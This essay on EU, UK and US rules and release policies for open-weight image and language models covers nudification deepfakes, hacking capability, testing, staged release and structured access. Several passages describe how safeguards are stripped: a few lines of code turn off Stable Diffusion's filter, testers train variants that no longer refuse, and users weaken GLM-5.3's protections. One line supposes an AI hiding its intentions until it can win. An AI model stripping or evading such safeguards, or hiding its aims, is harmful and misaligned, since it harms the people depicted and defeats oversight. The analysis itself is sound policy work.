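Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned supplying or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, after the Grok scandal.

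A supplier breaks the rule in either of two situations. In one, making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing people. In the other, the system was built for something else, but all of the following are true:

- its design or training makes such output foreseeable and reproducible;
- a user can get that output without "significant technical modification";
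- the supplier has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that a model does not break the rule just because it can draw a naked body. The preamble to the amendments states that the ban should not stop developers from building that ability. It also lists safeguards a supplier might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. William Fry doubts that contract terms alone could satisfy the test. If the firm is right, open-weight developers could no longer follow the common practice of publishing a model with only a list of forbidden uses.

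Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the general exemption for open-source systems does not cover systems that fall under the Act's bans. Releasing a system openly does reduce what its supplier must do afterwards. When people find a way around the safeguards, the supplier must take whatever corrective steps are reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases as an example. A regulator could hardly require the developer of a downloaded model to do more than correct its next version and warn users.

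How far the ban covers weights themselves is uncertain, because it applies to AI "systems". Elsewhere the Act treats a model as one component, which becomes a system when somebody adds others, such as a user interface. The most likely reading is this:

| What someone supplies | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A website or app for undressing people | Clearly banned |
| A general image editor, ready to use | Banned if it easily produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards |
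| General-purpose image weights alone | Unclear, since the weights may not be a "system" |
| A variant that puts a real person into pornography | Purpose clearly prohibited, but a small add-on file may not be a "system" either |

The phrase "significant technical modification" matters as much. Changing a few lines of code to turn off the filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion is surely not significant, while retraining a model for thousands of steps on pornography surely is. The common practice of downloading somebody else's variant and loading it with two clicks falls in between. If regulators call that insignificant, almost every open image model foreseeably produces intimate images and its developer needs strong safeguards. If they call it significant, responsibility passes from the developer to whoever made the variant. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the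 ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so it may still settle the point.

Either way, the test favours safeguards that are hard to remove. A developer that filters nudity out of its training data has a much better argument than one that attaches a filter to the finished model. This is the first binding rule that gives open-weight image developers a legal reason to use the more durable, though imperfect, methods.

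The EU ban on sexualized deepfakes does not cover all the images that prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, says that users had Grok put Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. That picture would be lawful under the new rule, which covers only exposed intimate parts and sexual activity. The preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither.

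### Enforcing it against applications

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but William Fry notes that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of business. Meta or xAI, which also have reputations to protect, would risk far more.

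Small operators are also hard to find. UA.News, citing the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still reachable in the EU on the day the ban took effect. That was too soon to judge the law, but 15 months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

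The Commission therefore began with the companies that lead people to the tools. On 2 December it sent formal questions to the Apple and Google app stores, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act. This seems sensible because an operator can move its website to another country in an afternoon, whereas Apple will not leave the European market over undressing apps.

The UK has also concentrated on tools made for abuse. In December 2025 its government announced a ban on creating or supplying tools designed to undress people. It had already gone further to protect children. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating CSAM, including "information in electronic form". That wording covers a model variant, because it is a file, and avoids the EU's difficulty over what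 counts as a system. Because possession is an offence, police who find the file on a private computer can act without proving that the owner generated an image. Both measures exclude a general model that somebody could misuse, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

### What platforms forbid and what they remove

Distribution platforms store many of the variants, but few laws require them to look for them. The EU ban applies to the first supply of a system and to its use. Hugging Face is normally neither the first supplier nor the user of a variant that a member of the public uploads. A regulator might argue that the company is closer to a supplier of the Spaces that run on its computers, but the Act does not address this case.

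The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal material when someone reports it. Only services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce the risks they create, including gender-based violence. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below the threshold, although the law also counts visitors without an account.

Most of the rules that apply are set by the platforms themselves. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. On paper, this is stricter than the law was in July 2025, when Transformer reported that neither the United States nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images.

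In practice, Hugging Face acted mainly when outsiders sent it a list. Transformer gave the company the addresses of the variants in its investigation, many of which had explicit file names. Hugging Face removed some and left others up, including a video variant whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15. It did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of the collection, and another short search found more of their files. This evidence comes from one week in 2025, and the company may have improved since. But a reporter found these files with little effort, so the difficulty was not technical.

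Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026 to find out how it enforces its policy. Her letter, which is on the Joint Economic Committee's website, followed the AI Forensics study of undressing tools on the platform. She asked what review a tool went through before the public could use it, how many tools the company had found that could make intimate images, how many it had removed, and how a person depicted in such an image could complain. She also asked which duties belonged to Hugging Face, to the person running a Space, and to the developer of the underlying model.

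That last question is a good one because each of the three can plausibly point to the other two. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, but as the committee's senior minority member she could not on her own compel the company to reply. A legal duty to publish the number of tools found and removed would be more dependable than a letter, and would let outsiders tell whether enforcement was improving.

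Civitai banned model variants depicting real people in 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Its earlier rule prohibited only sexual images of real people and had no effect once users had downloaded a variant's file. The payment companies did not want the business and could object without a court or regulator having to prove anything, and Civitai could not easily manage without them.

This pressure from payment companies was effective, but also slightly alarming for anyone worried about concentration of control. A handful of these companies can decide what a platform may host, without publishing a standard or allowing appeals. In this case they objected to something few people would defend, but they could as easily object to a lawful model, and the platform would again have little choice.

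Users then moved thousands of the banned variants to Hugging Face. If all platforms had the same rule and enforced it in the same way, users could not evade a ban by switching platforms.

### Users, and the sites where images appear

Once someone has a copy of the weights, the remaining rules apply to what that person does. William Fry explains that the EU ban does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal reasons, so such cases fall mainly under national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires every member state to criminalise, by June 2027, producing a sexual deepfake and making it publicly accessible if this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to criminalise making a deepfake and keeping it.

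The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The Act does not make it an offence to generate such an image of an adult. The UK is stricter. In 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create such an image or ask someone else to create one.

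All of these offences apply whether the model was open or closed, but someone who runs a model at home leaves less evidence than someone who uses a hosted service. In schools, the culprit is often obvious anyway because he has shown the picture to his friends.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that host user content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. It would cover a sexual preview picture on a model's download page but not the model itself, which is a file of numbers that produces images only when someone runs it. A victim could therefore have the picture removed while the model stayed available for download.

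*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK now also has a 48-hour removal deadline, while the EU has no fixed deadline. In late September, the researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. That total includes search results for pages that no longer exist and may never have held an image. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. For 22 members, a site displayed their portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. Such a page contains no illegal image, so a removal deadline would not affect it.

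A deadline also helps only if the victim has found the image and the site responds. Many of the sites in the study are small, anonymously run and based outside the EU. Even after authorities seized CFAKE, one of the best-known sites, in June 2026, Google still returned results from it for ten members nearly four months later. The EU's privacy law gives people a right to have search results removed, but Shultz and colleagues note that it works for one person and one web address at a time.

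Criminal law covers hacking in much the same way. Breaking into a computer, with any tool, was a crime in the United States and the UK decades before language models. The UK also makes it a crime to supply a tool believing it is likely to be used in an attack, which might cover some distributors of a program like ARTEX. These laws do little against Vapor Panda, because a hacker who works for a foreign government has no reason to fear arrest at home.

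### Why cyber rules turn on capability

Lawmakers have targeted acts in the case of intimate images and capability in the case of hacking, partly because of who can be punished. Many people who make intimate images live in the same town as the victim, and police can identify them. The crime is also easy to define, because it depends on consent. Hacking is harder to tell from legitimate security work, and the most serious attackers are often beyond the reach of the courts, which gives governments a stronger reason to keep the capability from spreading.

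Each approach leaves a gap that the other would have to fill. The capability rules miss image models. Stability AI reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train an early Stable Diffusion model. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is less than a fiftieth of the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. Only the second part of the EU's new ban could require such a developer to do anything about nudity before release, and that part may not cover model weights released on their own.

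The developer of a strong language model may have to test it and report the results, but still decides whether those results are acceptable. No Western law described here sets a level of hacking ability above which weights must stay private. China's draft would come closest to doing so for exports, but it would leave the judgement to officials.

The two kinds of rule also affect concentration of control differently. A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers is unaffected when a government bans undressing apps or punishes people who share fake nudes, but it could be denied K3's successor if a government decides that model is too capable to publish. A capability rule has to work before a model's release, so somebody must have the power to block it. The June 2026 order against Fable showed how a government may use such power when no statute requires it to give reasons.

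## Which release arrangements could limit both concentration and misuse?

Five proposals try to reduce misuse without giving anyone more power than necessary to block releases: mandatory testing, a voluntary framework that a Chinese developer helped write, delayed release, access without publication, and waiting until serious harm appears. They differ in who decides, what they do about concentration and each kind of misuse, and how badly they fail if one country or developer does not take part.

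These proposals are mostly about hacking and biological weapons. They hardly mention intimate images, so what each would do about NCII is largely inference.

### Mandatory testing

In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He pointed to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks the idea is close to a consensus, because the Trump administration has moved towards it too.

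Amodei does not say who would run the tests or what result should stop a release, and these choices determine how much power the scheme creates. Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do advanced work only if a few private companies let them. A government tester could become a similar gatekeeper. A published pass mark, a deadline for the tester and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to hold back a model because they dislike its developer.

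Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, hardly any frontier model could be released with open weights, but if testers had to prove that it was dangerous, some models would pass because nobody had found the right test. Amodei's proposal is compatible with either rule.

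Testing also takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's, but small developers can still do a fair amount. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the American start-up tested its open-weight Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and, to see what the models could do, trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. Exempting weaker models would spare most small developers this expense, and a government institute could pay for the rest.

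The tests need not take long. CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. A three-week wait would have done Z.ai little harm, but no American rule required one, so the results came too late to affect the release.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Cooperation on hacking looks harder, since several of the groups that investigators caught using AI in 2026 had links to the Chinese state. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, explores whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by groups other than states. Such an agreement might cover criminals, but it would not cover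 state-linked groups such as Vapor Panda.

If China did not take part, the tests would apply mostly to American and European developers, and most of the strongest open-weight models would not be covered. A government could keep untested models off its domestic cloud services, but attackers could rent machines in other countries.

Amodei's tests would not cover non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and an image model that runs on a gaming computer would probably not count as sufficiently capable. Adding a test for NCII would be easy. AI Forensics tested image editors by giving them a picture of a woman and asking them to undress her. The gatekeeper objection is also weaker here, because the model either produces the picture or refuses, which leaves officials little room for judgement.

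### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 leaves the decision with the developer and tells it how to decide. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like the developer's own.
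- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a well-resourced attacker has retrained it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should cross it at a lower capability than a closed one, because nobody can filter the requests it receives and it reaches every kind of attacker at once.

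The right gap between the thresholds for open and closed models depends on how well closed models' safeguards work in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model could succeed in 20% of attacks on small firms, but its developer's filters and account bans stop 90% of attempts. Attackers would then succeed 2% of the time. An open model with a success rate of only 2% would do the same harm, because nothing stops anyone from using it. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only half the attempts, the open model would need a 10% success rate to do as much harm.

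The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from variants without safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the model |
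| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends the release |

The red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but not NCII. The framework also applies only to general-purpose models near the frontier. A developer could therefore release an image model that undresses people in photos without violating the framework.

Z.ai sells access to the models that the framework covers, so it has an interest in lenient rules. Some of the framework goes against that interest, including the lower threshold for open models. But Tse and colleagues give no scores for assigning a model to a zone, and they ask for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions. METR met the same difficulty when it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for gpt-oss. Without clear criteria, a developer that wants to publish a model can usually justify doing so.

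In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same capability can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is. But a developer cannot publish weights in a country with well-defended hospitals and withhold them from one whose hospitals run old software. It has to either set the threshold for the least prepared country or accept that people there will suffer more, and the framework does not say which it should do.

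The framework lets most models stay open, so it concentrates control less than a general licensing system would. But it shifts some control to distribution platforms, which Tse and colleagues see as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once the developer has lost control. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a chip maker could decide who may download its customers' models.

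Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can ignore it. Özcan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August. Cornelißen also reports that running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. Two H200 chips could provide that much.

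Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 78%.

Accounts of GLM-5.3's staged release differ. Tse and colleagues describe vetted security partners testing the model first, followed by wider API access and then the weights. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and the API as available while Z.ai was still withholding the weights. Both accounts could be true if ordinary customers had a restricted version. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.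 If so, publishing the weights largely ended that restriction, since Z.ai could not enforce it on other people's machines.

Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. That is an average of nine per project. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities medium to high severity, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Many maintainers had two weeks to check the reports, write fixes and get people to install them, unless Z.ai had contacted them earlier.

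The new licence may matter more than the delay. GLM-5.2 came under the permissive MIT licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3 requires some large companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. In the attacks with the clearest evidence, hackers used hosted models, so reviewing hosts addresses a known route of attack. But smaller hosts are exempt, and Z.ai gains some control over who may compete with its own service.

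Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release and found strong exploit ability, comparable in some tests to that of its own Mythos Preview from April. Anthropic also found that users could weaken the model's safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor and ran the tests itself, but the result fits AISI's estimate that open models would catch up with the April jump between August and November. The model was still very good at hacking after whatever strengthening Z.ai did in those two weeks.

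Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so he is not a neutral judge. The precedent still has some value because a company that has delayed one release for safety will find it harder to claim that it can't delay the next.

### Delay and the adaptation buffer

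The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner notes that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Regulators can therefore enforce a rule on frontier models by watching a few enormous clusters, but to keep a fixed ability away from criminals for good, they would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to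 a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation, even though the weapons depend on a scarce material. Model weights are much easier to copy than enriched uranium.

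Toner therefore wants to use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. She suggests training critical infrastructure operators, building new frontier models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from large attacks. She stresses that these are only illustrations and that she is not a cybersecurity expert. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

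She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay publication for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts sooner without reducing openness.

Deliberately delaying release works like a longer capability lag. If half of the systems that still need an update install it every h months, holding the weights back for another d months multiplies the share still exposed by (1/2)^(d/h). The update speeds below are invented.

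| Time for half of the remaining systems to update | Delay of half a month | Delay of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29% fewer exposed | 98% fewer |
| 3 months | 11% fewer | 75% fewer |
| 12 months | 3% fewer | 29% fewer |

A two-week delay like Z.ai's does very little for slow organisations, which most need help. A six-month delay would do much more, but it would add to a lag in hacking ability that AISI already puts at four to seven months. Open models would then be about a year behind, and closed developers could charge more and dictate terms more easily. Defenders who cannot get a closed model, such as a foreign bank cut off by an export order, would also have to wait longer for one they can use.

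The buffer is nearly useless against NCII because no software update can protect a person's likeness, and open image models that produce convincing nudes are already in circulation. Schools, police and platforms could use the extra time to prepare for better video models, but Toner does not discuss this.

A delay also lasts only as long as the shortest one any developer chooses. If five companies each hold back a model for six months and a sixth publishes an equally capable one after a month, the buffer ends after a month. Toner adds that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. ARTEX, a mild example, made existing models more useful to attackers without anybody publishing new weights.

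### Access without publication

Developers can offer some of what people want from open weights without publishing them. Tse and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and others for the Centre for the Governance of AI on alternative ways to pursue the aims of open source. One alternative is structured access, in which approved users work with a model under set conditions while the developer keeps the weights.

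Thinking Machines describes a staged release. Selected defenders use the model first, followed by the public through a monitored service. Vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. The company also recommends hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer may then publish the weights, but only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so it benefits if others adopt this stage. It admits it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

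Hosted fine-tuning gives a customer most of the practical benefits of an open model, but the provider still decides who may use it. A hospital that depends on such a service can lose it overnight, as Fable's customers did.

Konwinski's alternative to what he calls "openness at all costs" is a research commons, a shared institution that would give scientists from many organisations the computing power, staff and advanced models to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He points to the internet, whose basic protocols stayed open because particular people chose to keep them open at critical moments, even though telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to want control.

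The two alternatives address different parts of the case against concentrated control:

| Argument | Structured access | Research commons |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure | No help, since a developer or government can end access | Some help, if the commons runs or publishes models |
| Inspection | Considerable help, but only for approved researchers | Considerable help for its members |
| Market power | Little help | Some help, by supporting work outside the largest companies |
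| Political power | Almost no help | Some help, if no single government pays for it |

The commons is the only one of these proposals that would do much to widen access to training compute, which publishing weights barely affects. It is also the only one that works if others don't join, because a single country or group of countries could build it. But it would be expensive, and Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private labs. He hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those labs overlook, which may happen, although underfunded groups often make this claim.

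Someone would also have to decide which researchers get computing time and whether the commons publishes its models' weights. If it published a model that was very good at hacking, a public institution would face the same dispute that developers face now.

Structured access limits misuse if the provider makes an effort to prevent it. OpenAI's handling of DALL-E 2 suggests that this can work well against intimate-image misuse, and Grok shows that structured access fails when the provider does not try. It also fails when somebody else releases an equivalent open-weight model, because attackers who lose their accounts can download that model instead.

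### Waiting for serious harm

Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against limiting open weights yet. In his view, people hate making sacrifices to prepare for a disaster but readily accept drastic measures once one has begun. He therefore thinks campaigning for early limits uses up a lot of goodwill and usually fails. He would save that effort for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

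Alexander does not think hacking is such a danger, because he expects criminals to use open models for attacks that cause billions of dollars in damage, and the government to act then, long before the internet collapses. He expects a similar warning for bioterrorism, because he thinks AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. But he admits that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to provide that warning. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defenders can win.

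This policy is initially the best of the five for limiting concentration because nobody decides which models can be released, but it could later become the worst. Alexander expects the government to "panic and ban open-weights AI", and a ban written in a panic is unlikely to include a published pass mark or a right of appeal.

The other main objection is that a ban after a disaster would stop the next model, but everyone would keep the one that caused the disaster. Whatever the last model released before the ban can do would remain available permanently. That may be tolerable if abilities grow slowly, but much less so if they jump, as they did among closed models in April 2026.

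The warning may also be hard to recognise. The Vapor Panda campaign began two months after Alexander's essay, and investigators could not say whether the attackers had used downloaded weights. Alexander could fairly answer that this evidence would not have justified a ban on open weights. But if the evidence is always this poor, harm could build up for years without any event that clearly justifies a response.

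Alexander mentions child pornography and harassment once, in a list of crimes that open models could assist, but argues only from hacking and bioterrorism. The serious harm he proposes to wait for has already happened with intimate images. Governments reacted roughly as he would predict, with the EU adding its ban on sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal. This partly supports his view of politics, but the ban came more than three years after Stable Diffusion's release, and the models and pictures still exist.

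### One developer, two models

Suppose a developer is about to publish a language model and an image model. The language model is as good at hacking as the best closed model was four months ago. The image model can produce realistic nudity, and a user can easily get it to undress a person in a photograph.

| Proposal | Language model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Tested, and published unless it fails a pass mark that nobody has yet set | Probably exempt |
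| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Probably yellow, so staged release | Outside the framework |
| Delay | Held back while defenders prepare | Held back to little purpose |
| Structured access | Offered through a monitored service | Offered through a service that checks photographs and results |
| No limits yet | Published now | Published now |

Whether to publish the language model depends heavily on what people can already download. Thinking Machines published Inkling partly because models of similar or greater ability in dangerous fields were already public. This developer probably can't give that reason. Its model's four-month lag is at the short end of AISI's range, so the model is likely to be one of the best open models for hacking, if not the best. Publishing it would end, for everyone, a buffer that would otherwise last until the next developer caught up.

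The developer could reasonably combine several proposals by having outsiders test a version without refusals, using the model to find flaws in important software, reporting them to the maintainers, and publishing the weights a fixed time after the fixes come out. Two weeks seems too short for that, but a few months seems defensible. If the tests showed that the model was far more capable than every public model, the developer would have good reason to keep to structured access for longer, though waiting would have little point if an equivalent model appeared in the meantime.

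None of this helps with the image model, because waiting produces no defence. The developer could instead filter nudity out of the training data and publish the resulting model, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. People could restore some of the model's ability to produce nudity, and artists would lose lawful uses, but a teenager could no longer make a nude image of a classmate by typing one sentence. A developer that wanted to keep nudity could offer that version only as a service that refuses photographs of real people.

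### Where the two aims conflict

For a model that is very good at hacking, limiting concentration of control unavoidably conflicts with limiting misuse. Nobody can take away a copy that someone runs themselves, which protects a hospital from a government order or a company's change of policy but also protects a criminal. No licence or release schedule can make the weights permanent for the hospital and revocable for the criminal. Keeping such a model from attackers means withholding it from everyone without approval, which leaves control over access with whoever grants approval.

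An official who could delay a release for six months, but had to publish reasons and start again to extend the delay, would have much less power than one who could refuse for good. Attackers would still get the model eventually, so the delay would help only if defenders used it.

Tools made for sexual abuse present no such conflict. When a government bans a website that makes fake nude images of real people, or a file that puts a named woman into pornography, nobody loses an AI system they depend on. The ban does not require anyone to approve general-purpose models before release, and a court can judge a tool after its release by what it was made to do. A vague definition could still catch an ordinary image model, and platforms might remove lawful material to be safe. A narrow rule about tools made or adapted for abuse avoids most of this. Websites in a country that refuses to join in will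 remain reachable, but other countries can still act against app stores, search engines and payment services within their own borders.

Hacking has no equally clear-cut category, because legitimate testers and criminals use the same tools, including ARTEX. The nearest equivalent is a duty on companies that host models to investigate abuse and close the accounts responsible. This duty would cover the hosted services that attackers used in the best-documented cases of 2026, but it would not affect a hospital that runs its own copy of a model.
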